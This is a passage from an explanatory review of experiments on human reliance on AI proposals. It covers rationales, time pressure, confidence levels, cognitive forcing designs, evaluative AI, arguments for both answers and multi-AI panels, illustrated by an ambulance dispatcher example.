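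The most convincing explanation is that rationales help when reviewers can check them and mislead when they can't. The MIT Solve experiment provides an unusually direct comparison, because the same evaluators used the same AI for criteria they could check against facts and for criteria that depended on their own judgment. Adding a rationale did not change how often they followed the AI on the factual criteria, but it raised compliance by 12 points on the subjective ones. Mouse-click data also showed that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale, which may have given them something to check.

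The census task belongs with the subjective criteria. A rationale can mention that a person is 45 and has a degree, but the participant can already see this, and these facts don't establish what the person earns. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied a task with no right answer to check. Fifty specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent that argued for one of two defensible methods, chosen by a coin flip. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This shows that expertise is little protection when nothing can prove the AI wrong. But every participant received the agent's arguments, so the experiment does not show how many would have followed a suggestion without them.

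But being able to check a rationale doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't do it. The fact-checkers opened the evidence less often when they had an explanation, and the 2026 version of the MIT Solve paper attributes its disappointing result to evaluators reading the rationale instead of checking for themselves. The maze experiments showed that whether people check depends on how much effort it takes, and it presumably also depends on how much time they have.

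The reviewer also needs subject knowledge or private information to contribute. The players in the quiz tournament knew the subject, and the participants in the secondary experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI* had private information. Most people who classify census records have neither. A rationale can't supply either, so it can help them mainly by persuading them to follow the AI more often. This is more likely to bring their accuracy closer to the AI's than to raise it above the AI's.

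Researchers have mostly identified these conditions by comparing finished experiments, which differ in many other ways. An organization can test its own rationales more directly by hiding them for a random half of the proposals and comparing how often reviewers follow wrong proposals in each half. If reviewers follow 70% of wrong proposals without rationales, the organization needs about 90 wrong proposals in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% with rationales. If one proposal in five is wrong, the test needs about 900 proposals in total, and someone has to establish afterwards which of them were wrong.

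## What time pressure changes

The last premise of the argument for confidence levels and rationales is that the reviewer can use them well in the time available. Few of the experiments described so far tested this premise, because unlike a dispatcher, most participants could take as long as they liked.

A person is under time pressure when she has, or feels she has, less time than she needs to decide carefully. With a hard deadline, she can no longer decide once time runs out, for instance when the ambulance reaches the junction where the roads to the two hospitals split. A visible clock creates pressure even if nothing happens when it reaches zero. In a queue, no single case has a deadline, but every minute she spends on one keeps the next caller waiting. The time to see a case can also be limited separately from the time to decide it. If a caller hangs up after 20 seconds, the dispatcher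 may have several minutes to decide but has to rely on her notes.

A reviewer working through a queue can use ten seconds saved on one case for the next. If each case has its own deadline, finishing early gains nothing. Reviewers with a queue therefore have more reason to accept proposals without reading them, so a result from one kind of time pressure may not hold for another.

### Anchoring on the proposal

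*Anchoring* is the usual explanation for why hurried people follow an AI more. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people who start from a given answer adjust away from it step by step and tend to stop too early. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to AI proposals, drawing on later work that treats stopping early as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. If so, people with less time should stop sooner and end up closer to the proposal.

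Rastogi and colleagues also describe anchoring mathematically. In a simplified version of their model, the odds that a reviewer gives to the proposed option are

odds = *E* × *A*ᵝ × *P*,

where *P* is the odds she starts with, *E* is how strongly the facts of the case favor the option, and *A* is how strongly the AI's recommendation favors it. An unbiased reviewer has β = 1, and an anchored one has a higher β.

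Suppose the dispatcher has no initial preference (*P* = 1), and the symptoms favor the General by 6 to 1. The software proposes the University Hospital and is right 80% of the time, which favors that hospital by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. An unbiased dispatcher gets odds of 4/6 for the University Hospital, a probability of 40%, and chooses the General. With β = 1.5, the proposal counts as 8 to 1, the odds become 8/6, and she follows the proposal.

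Time pressure could also lead her to follow the proposal without any such bias. She can read the proposal in a second, but considering the symptoms takes longer. If she only has time to see that they favor the General by 2 to 1, the odds for the University Hospital are 4/2, so she follows the proposal even though she gives it no more weight than it deserves.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time helps people reject a wrong proposal. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practised on 15 cases with the right answers, then decided 36 cases with an AI's predictions. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. In eight cases where the AI had been right, the researchers reversed its prediction, which produced mistakes that participants knew enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions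 when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. It is fairly certain that rejections rose with time, but not by how much, since the estimated trend allows for a rise of anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points between 10 and 25 seconds.

People may judge better when they have more time, with or without an AI. In a second experiment, when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. People who also saw the AI's prediction were right only 37.5% of the time. Both groups had the same 25 seconds, so the wrong prediction must have led many people to the wrong answer.

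However, this pull may not be anchoring. The researchers had led participants to believe that the AI was right 85% of the time, so some may have deliberately deferred to it, which is sensible when the AI is better than a hurried person. The remedy depends on the cause. People who defer on purpose will do so less if they learn that the AI is unreliable, but people who anchor, and so stop adjusting too early, need more time or a different starting point.

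### Prescribing medicines to aliens

The most detailed experiments on AI proposals under time pressure are in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Online participants prescribed medicines to fictional sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, often through an intermediate condition.

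In one puzzle, the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers were the best treatment because their rule used four of the alien's symptoms. Vitamins were also correct, but their rule used only three. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

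The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. Every recommendation came with a reason that named the intermediate condition (here, low blood pressure). Some participants saw the recommendation and reason with the puzzle (recommendation-first). Others answered alone, then saw the recommendation and reason and could change their answer (decision-first). A third group got a random mix of recommendation-first puzzles, decision-first puzzles and puzzles with no AI help. A smaller group worked without AI throughout.

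Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. At zero, the second clock turned red and kept counting into negative numbers, but participants could still answer. Everyone, with or without clocks, tried to treat as many aliens as possible in a fixed time, and the best performer in each group earned a bonus. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding visible clocks to a task that already had a time limit.

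In the second, more informative experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without clocks. Overreliance here is the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that they followed.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Recommendation-first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Decision-first | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
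| **With clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Recommendation-first | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Decision-first | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first took just over half as long and followed many more of its inferior and wrong recommendations. But their accuracy fell only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. The AI's advantage grew from 11 points to 23, so it helped people more even as they overrelied on it more.

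Of every 100 recommendations, 40 were not the best, so the rise in overreliance from 0.41 to 0.59 means people followed about seven more of these. But a hurried person working alone would have got many of the same puzzles wrong, and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. Reporting only overreliance would make the AI look more harmful under pressure, when it had probably become more useful. It is less certain that the advantage of having AI grew under pressure than that there was an advantage, because only about 20 people worked without AI in each condition.

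Whether speed was worth the extra overreliance depends on what happens to patients who wait. A participant who sees the recommendation first takes 41 seconds per alien, treats about 29 in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points. Someone who decides first takes 55 seconds per alien, treats about 22 and earns about 17 points. If untreated patients die, seeing the recommendation first is clearly better. If they can safely wait and a wrong medicine can kill, deciding first may be worth the extra 14 seconds, although the difference in accuracy between the two groups (0.74 and 0.76) was not statistically significant.

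### Why the first experiment missed the effect

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without clocks. Among people who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

The likely reason is that people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, so the first experiment compared people under time pressure with people who had recently been under it. Those who started without clocks behaved differently in that first shift than in their later shift without clocks, after they had experienced time pressure. Participants who saw recommendations first averaged 48 seconds per alien without clocks in the first experiment, compared with 76 seconds in the second, where the people without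 clocks never saw any.

Practice could explain some of this, since people also get faster as they learn a task. The second experiment avoids both problems because nobody switched conditions and both groups had the same amount of practice. If the habit of haste persists, dispatchers might keep accepting proposals without reading them in the quiet hour after a busy one. A 20-minute session can't show how long the habit lasts.

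Some people consistently overrelied much more than others. When Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by overreliance, the less overreliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, even when timed, while the other half did not clearly beat the AI. This is partly true by definition, because people who follow fewer bad recommendations tend to score higher. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely, so an ambulance service would have to identify overreliant dispatchers from their records.

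### When the reviewer has already answered

If people stay close to their starting point, a reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's proposal should stay close to her own answer. Time pressure might then make her follow the AI less.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two periods that most experiments combine: the time to look at the case before giving a first answer and the time to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. Shortening the first period had no consistent effect on reliance on the AI, because the effect depended on the task. Shortening the second usually reduced reliance. In general, participants tended to keep their first answers.

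How software divides a reviewer's time can change the mistakes she makes, even if the total stays the same. Suppose a dispatcher has 40 seconds to decide on a case. If she spends 35 seconds on her own answer and five on the AI's proposal, she may keep a wrong answer because she can't take in the reasons against it. If the proposal appears after five seconds, she has 35 seconds to consider it but little judgment of her own to compare it with.

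In the second alien experiment, the clocks slightly increased overreliance, from 0.36 to 0.44, even among people who answered first. Swaroop and colleagues note that this result probably depends on how hurried people were in each period, which the study did not vary separately.

The study's data suggest that answering first under time pressure helps overreliant people on hard puzzles. In the group that got a random mix of help, the more overreliant participants scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The less overreliant participants did about as well on hard puzzles either way and were faster with the recommendation first. These comparisons are exploratory and involve perhaps 20 people on each side, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as a basis for designing software.

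### Rationales under a time limit

Every recommendation in the alien experiments came with a reason, so the experiments can't show whether the reasons helped, hurt or had no effect. The reasons were unusually easy to check. A participant who read "low blood pressure" could find the two relevant rules and confirm that tranquilizers were a correct treatment.

But this did not prove that tranquilizers were the best treatment. If the AI had recommended vitamins, its reason would have been just as easy to confirm, and a participant in a hurry could have stopped checking there and earned half a point. Swaroop and colleagues included inferior medicines partly because they expected people to accept them more readily than wrong ones. A quick check can therefore increase overreliance when reviewers use it to answer an easier question than the one they have to decide.

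*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared people with and without explanations under a time limit. The 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone answered first, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. About a third saw only the verdict, a third also saw highlights on the words that influenced it, and a third also saw a short text in which ChatGPT argued for it. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

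For a third of the reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each right answer. For another third they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

Without a time limit or penalty, the ChatGPT texts helped people correct their mistakes when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) and keep their right answers when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). The time limit canceled this benefit. It also lowered both measures among people who saw highlights, which means they became worse at choosing when to follow the AI, rather than simply following it more.

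Participants took about 20 seconds per review under the time limit, compared with about 30 without it. Many could have used another ten seconds and still earned the bonus. Haduong and Smith suggest that slowing down people who hurry more than the deadline requires could help.

The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts under the time limit and would initially have been right on about half of them, which leaves about two cases per person for measuring relative self-reliance. The statistical models also combine all three payment schemes into a single measure of pressure. Accuracy fell as pressure rose, but the models don't isolate the time limit's effect or test whether it changed the value of the explanations.

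In Greinecker's master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (2025), 239 people looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures while an AI suggested whether he was there. The suggestion appeared alone, with a confidence level, with highlights on the picture as an explanation, or with both. Half of the decisions had a time limit. The time limit lowered people's accuracy and their confidence in their answers, but increased their trust in the AI and how often they followed its suggestions.

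The highlights made people faster and more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate. They increased reliance on the AI mainly when it correctly said that Waldo was in the picture or wrongly said that he wasn't. This fits the argument about checkable rationales. Anyone can confirm in a second that a highlighted figure is Waldo, but a highlight can't show that he is missing, and confirming that takes a search of the whole picture. Greinecker points out that a doctor might similarly accept a wrong suggestion that a patient has no tumor.

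Reading a rationale also takes time that the reviewer could spend on the case. The two sentences on the dispatcher's screen in the first section have 31 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, she needs almost eight seconds to read them before checking anything, which is about half her time if she has 15 seconds. It would probably help to begin with the fact she can check fastest, since she may not reach the end.

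### Pathologists, officers and pilots

Professionals might resist these effects because they know the task better and are used to working fast. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with at least 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI also marked the cells it had counted. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second clock ran and the image blurred after seven and a half seconds. Participants could still enter an estimate after the clock ran out, so the pressure came from the clock and the limited viewing time.

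Participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure (0.55) than without it (0.49), a statistically significant difference. These figures are weights of advice, as in the judge-advisor experiments, not the share of proposals that people followed.

The formula, a variant of the earlier one, also counts ordinary inconsistency as influence:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

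If a pathologist first estimated 40%, the AI estimated 60%, and her final estimate was 30%, the weight would be 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. The weight is positive even though she moved away from the AI's estimate. Two estimates made two weeks apart will differ somewhat even without advice, and probably differ more when the image blurs after a few seconds. Some of the rise in weight could therefore come from less consistent estimates rather than greater reliance. The weight also doesn't show whether the estimates became more accurate.

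Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make pathologists favor the AI more when it agreed with their own mistaken estimates. This tendency was slightly weaker under pressure (a coefficient of 0.56, versus 0.65 without it). They suggest that hurried pathologists followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them. They also note that pathologists normally face a stack of cases rather than a countdown for each one, so the experiment may not show how they behave at work.

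In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers act as drone operators. Participants had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, and lost the chance to decide if they were too slow. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong, and in others it would stop enemy forces but endanger civilians. In half of the experiment, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had read the scenario.

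The researchers predicted that participants would rely more on the AI when they had only four seconds, but reported that time pressure had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants may still have relied on the AI more, because if it recommends attacking about as often as not attacking, people could follow it much more often without changing the overall share of attacks. Testing reliance would require counting how often participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations.

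Participants felt less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with four. It was also lower with the AI (69.1) than without it (75.2). Organizations that keep a person in charge so that someone feels answerable for the decision should know that time pressure and AI advice may both slightly weaken that feeling.

Salatino and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that measured mistakes more directly. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, and people performed worse with less time, whether or not they had an automated aid. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, and they noticed fewer of the mistakes in that advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

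A confidence level could be especially useful to someone with so little time, because she can read it faster than a rationale. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the system's confidence had trust that matched its performance better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A dispatcher's case can also change while she is deciding, for instance if the crew reports a new symptom, and a confidence level from a minute earlier may then be wrong.

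### More time for doubtful proposals

When time is scarce, reviewers should spend it where it prevents the most mistakes. Extra time may make them more accurate when the AI's confidence is low but less accurate when it is high, because they start to overrule correct proposals. Rastogi and colleagues proved that if this holds, reviewers should spend as little time as possible on high-confidence cases and the rest on the others.

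In a test of the rule, 479 people did the student task. The AI received only seven of the ten facts about each student, so that participants would have some advantage over it. Half of the 40 cases had low AI confidence (below 75%). Under the rule, participants had 25 seconds for these and 10 seconds for the rest. Other groups had the same average time per case, but it was divided equally or at random.

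| Group | Right in all cases | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| With AI, equal time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| With AI, time divided at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| With AI, more time for low confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time. Extra time by itself hardly helped people reject the mistakes the AI made with low confidence. When the screen also showed the confidence level, people caught about six percentage points more of these mistakes, but their overall accuracy was no better than that of people working without the AI. No group saw the confidence level with equal time for every case, so showing it may have produced the whole improvement.

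Extra time had helped much more in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had chosen mistakes that participants could recognize. In the second, the AI made its own mistakes, and some of those cases were difficult for people too. Unexpectedly, people who got more time for doubtful cases without an explanation followed the AI less often when its confidence was high (84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they had the most time to think about its worst predictions.

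### Dividing a minute among three proposals

A dispatcher who sees confidence levels can apply a similar rule herself. Suppose three proposals for three patients arrive together, marked 95%, 80% and 55%, and she has one minute to check them. Assume that if a proposal is wrong, each 20 seconds she spends on it gives her a 50% chance of finding the mistake. Assume also that she corrects every mistake she finds and never overturns a right proposal.

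If the confidence levels are accurate, 100 such sets of three contain 5 + 20 + 45 = 70 wrong proposals. The table shows how many a reviewer would find in each period of checking.

| Confidence level | Wrong proposals | First 20 seconds | Next 20 seconds | Last 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 45 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 5.6 |

The reviewer has three 20-second periods and should spend each where she will find the most mistakes. She should spend two on the proposal marked 55%, finding 22.5 mistakes in the first and 11.25 in the second. She should spend the third on the proposal marked 80%, finding 10, and leave no time for the one marked 95%. She finds about 44 of the 70 mistakes this way, compared with 35 if she divides the minute equally and 39 if she spends it all on the most doubtful proposal.

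Now suppose the software is overconfident about one kind of case, so that proposals marked 95% are right only 60% of the time. There are then 40 + 20 + 45 = 105 mistakes, 40 of them in proposals she never checks.

| Seconds for 95% / 80% / 55% | Mistakes found if the levels are accurate | Mistakes found if "95%" means 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 | 35 | 52.5 |
| 0 / 20 / 40 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
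| 20 / 0 / 40 | 36.25 | 53.75 |

Her split still finds about 44 mistakes, but an equal split would now find about 53. In this example, following the confidence levels finds 8.75 more mistakes than an equal split if the levels are accurate, and 8.75 fewer if the 95% is overstated this badly. She would do better to ignore them if she thought such an overstatement was more likely than not.

Overconfidence distorts how she divides the minute less if it affects all proposals equally. Suppose the proposals are actually right 80%, 65% and 40% of the time, each 15 points below the number on the screen. The best division is still 0, 20 and 40 seconds, because the most doubtful proposals are still the most likely to be wrong. But she will misjudge whether a minute is enough. Based on the numbers on the screen, she will expect about 26 undetected mistakes in 100 sets, but there will be about 53, so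 she may fail to call a colleague when she should.

The harm from each mistake also matters. If a mistake with the first patient would be more than four times as harmful as one with the second, she should move the 20 seconds from the proposal marked 80% to the one marked 95%, since 2.5 × 4 = 10. If the symptoms in the doubtful case are ambiguous and the crew has nothing to add, another 40 seconds with the same facts may reveal no mistakes. She should then check the other two proposals and, if possible, leave the doubtful one to a stroke specialist.

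Rastogi and colleagues recommend spending at least some time on high-confidence proposals in case the confidence levels are wrong. The dispatcher can do some of this checking in quiet hours by thoroughly reviewing ten past proposals marked 95%. If such proposals are right 95% of the time, she has only about a 1% chance of finding three or more mistakes among the ten. If they are right 60% of the time, the chance is about 83%.

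## Ways of presenting proposals that make reviewers think first

So far the dispatcher has seen a recommendation and the reasons for it. She has to think of any reasons against it, or for the other hospital, herself. The software could instead ask for her choice first, list the evidence for and against each hospital without recommending either, or show her the opinions of several AIs. These designs are meant to make her think about the patient, not just about whether to trust the software.

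### Answering, asking or waiting first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a person's quick judgment as they make a decision, so that they think it through. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacements with reasons.

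Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
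| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. On the meals it got wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people without AI. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the full decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance (from 30% to 26%) could easily have been due to chance.

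Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. However, the forcing designs did not get significantly lower average ratings for trust or willingness to use the system, so the evidence that people dislike them is moderate.

People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. On the full decision, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that was not statistically significant. Such a design might therefore help least with dispatchers who are not inclined to think a case through.

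### The argument for evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that forcing designs leave the main problem in place. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what he thinks you should do and defends it, and Miller says forcing designs just make him pause before he speaks. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller's audience at a talk had to choose between the two, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

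Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. His argument has four premises.

1. People decide well when they think of a few likely options and look for evidence both for and against them.
2. A recommendation with a rationale usually gives evidence for one option and against the others, so people fixate on that option or dismiss the advice.
3. Delaying the recommendation does not change which evidence people get.
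4. Evidence for and against each option supports the way people decide well, and gives them no recommendation to follow blindly.

Conclusion: for important decisions that are rare enough to allow some time, software should help people evaluate the options instead of recommending one.

Miller supports premise 1 with a study by Rudolph of trainee anesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. This is good evidence about people with medical training, but someone who knows little about a subject may have no first idea worth testing.

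Premise 2 describes common practice, but a recommendation could also come with the strongest evidence against it. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the benefit comes from removing the recommendation or from adding the missing evidence.

Premise 4 is the weakest because people can also follow evidence blindly. Someone also still has to choose what an evaluative system emphasizes. Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diseases as likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that bleeding and scarring support it, while itching and an asymmetric shape count against it. Highlighting three diseases is itself advice, and like any shortlist, it may leave out the right one.

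Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. But he argues that people will be more willing to engage when they control which options to examine. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether it is true.

### Tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Their software calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price:

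weight of evidence = log [*P*(feature | this price) / *P*(feature | any other price)].

If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of the others have an excellent kitchen, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so an excellent kitchen counts in favor of a high price. A feature with a ratio below 1 has a negative weight and counts against a high price.

One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence on that price. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The last group saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction.

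| | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average minutes for the task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The middle group's results help answer the question that premise 2 leaves open. Hiding the prediction accounts for nearly all of the drop in agreement with wrong predictions, but it also made people miss many correct ones. When the evidence on the other prices was added, people got most of these right.

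In a follow-up experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those shown evidence on all prices used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. But for one expensive house, the evidence uniformly favored a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone wrongly chose medium. Removing a recommendation therefore doesn't prevent a mistake when the evidence also supports it.

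A later experiment was less favorable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those given only a recommendation took 28.9, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The house experiment showed no such difference in time, probably because everyone in it had evidence to read.

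Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell real themes from false ones:

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a threshold of 0, which is neutral. Someone who accepts 50% and 2% is about equally good at telling them apart but has a threshold of about 1, so she makes fewer false accusations and misses more.

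Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on it. People who knew more about the task judged better, but their knowledge was unrelated to the threshold. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, people without AI had an estimated threshold of 1.16, far above neutral, so lowering it may have better balanced the two kinds of mistakes. The shift matters more in Benk and Miller's motivating example, a forensic analyst identifying suspects, because a false match can be very harmful.

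### Arguments for both answers

Software can also write an argument for each answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this as a method of *scalable oversight*, helping people check AI systems that are more capable than they are. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave an answer, talked to an AI and then answered again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the AI directly, it had guessed right on three of each participant's four questions.

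Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for participants who didn't read the arguments and 75% for the AI alone. The overall gain from the arguments was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were more accurate when the AI's guess was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right. They also moved less toward the guess. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the guess and moved by the average amount would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

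Arguments for both answers may have a small benefit that the experiment could not confirm, because each group gave only 96 answers to questions the AI had guessed wrong. But the participants who read the arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376, against 0.329), probably because they were less confident in an AI that was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the AI's original guess was wrong. In 20, the AI switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would not expose a mistake that the AI makes consistently.

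In a second experiment, reviewers had much more time, with about 20 minutes for online research per question. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions and saw an answer and argument from GPT-4 for each one. Half also received AI-written suggestions of what to check. Freelancers with the suggestions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, while GPT-4 got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Time to think is evidently not enough if reviewers lack the background to recognize a mistake.

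### Several AI advisors

Disagreement between AIs could also alert the reviewer to a mistake. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With five AIs, this rises to 84%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered each case before reading the AIs' predictions and explanations. Three AIs led to better decisions than one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but the difference on reoffending was not significant. Five AIs did not improve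 decisions further.

People found it hard to disagree with a unanimous panel of AIs. The table shows how often participants with three AIs kept a right answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer when the majority was right.

| | All three AIs agree | One AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
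| Dating | 32% | 65% |
| **Corrected a wrong answer** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people much better at sticking with right answers but worse at giving up wrong ones. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

Following a unanimous panel can be rational. Three independent AIs of this quality would be right in 93% of the cases on which they agree. But the AIs that Tsuchiya and Baba used were all decision trees trained on the same data, so they probably shared many mistakes. That would make their agreement weaker evidence, like agreement among repeated answers from one model.

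*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining panels with Miller's approach. Several evaluative models would exchange evidence for and against each option, and formal argumentation methods would track how the arguments affect one another. This is a research agenda, and its value to reviewers is still unknown.

### Giving advice or prompting reflection

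*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the research company the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, and another could click for advice from a chatbot. A third group was shown the advice automatically and had to engage with the chatbot before answering. For the last group, the chatbot was instructed to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

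The scenarios tested familiar biases. In one, a taxi driver chooses a route that makes 11% of drivers late for the airport over one that makes 15% late. Some participants read that the trip went well and others that the passenger missed the flight. Without AI advice, the bad outcome increased the share of people who would take the worse route next time by 32 percentage points. Among participants shown AI advice, the increase was 10 points.

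Advice also reduced the effect of money already spent on a meeting room (from 29 points to 16) and of a random number on estimates of daily births in the United States. The chatbot that encouraged reflection helped less than the one that gave advice in both the taxi and meeting-room scenarios. Its clearest effect was on a pair of moral dilemmas, where it made people's two answers more consistent if they saw the dilemmas in one of the two orders.

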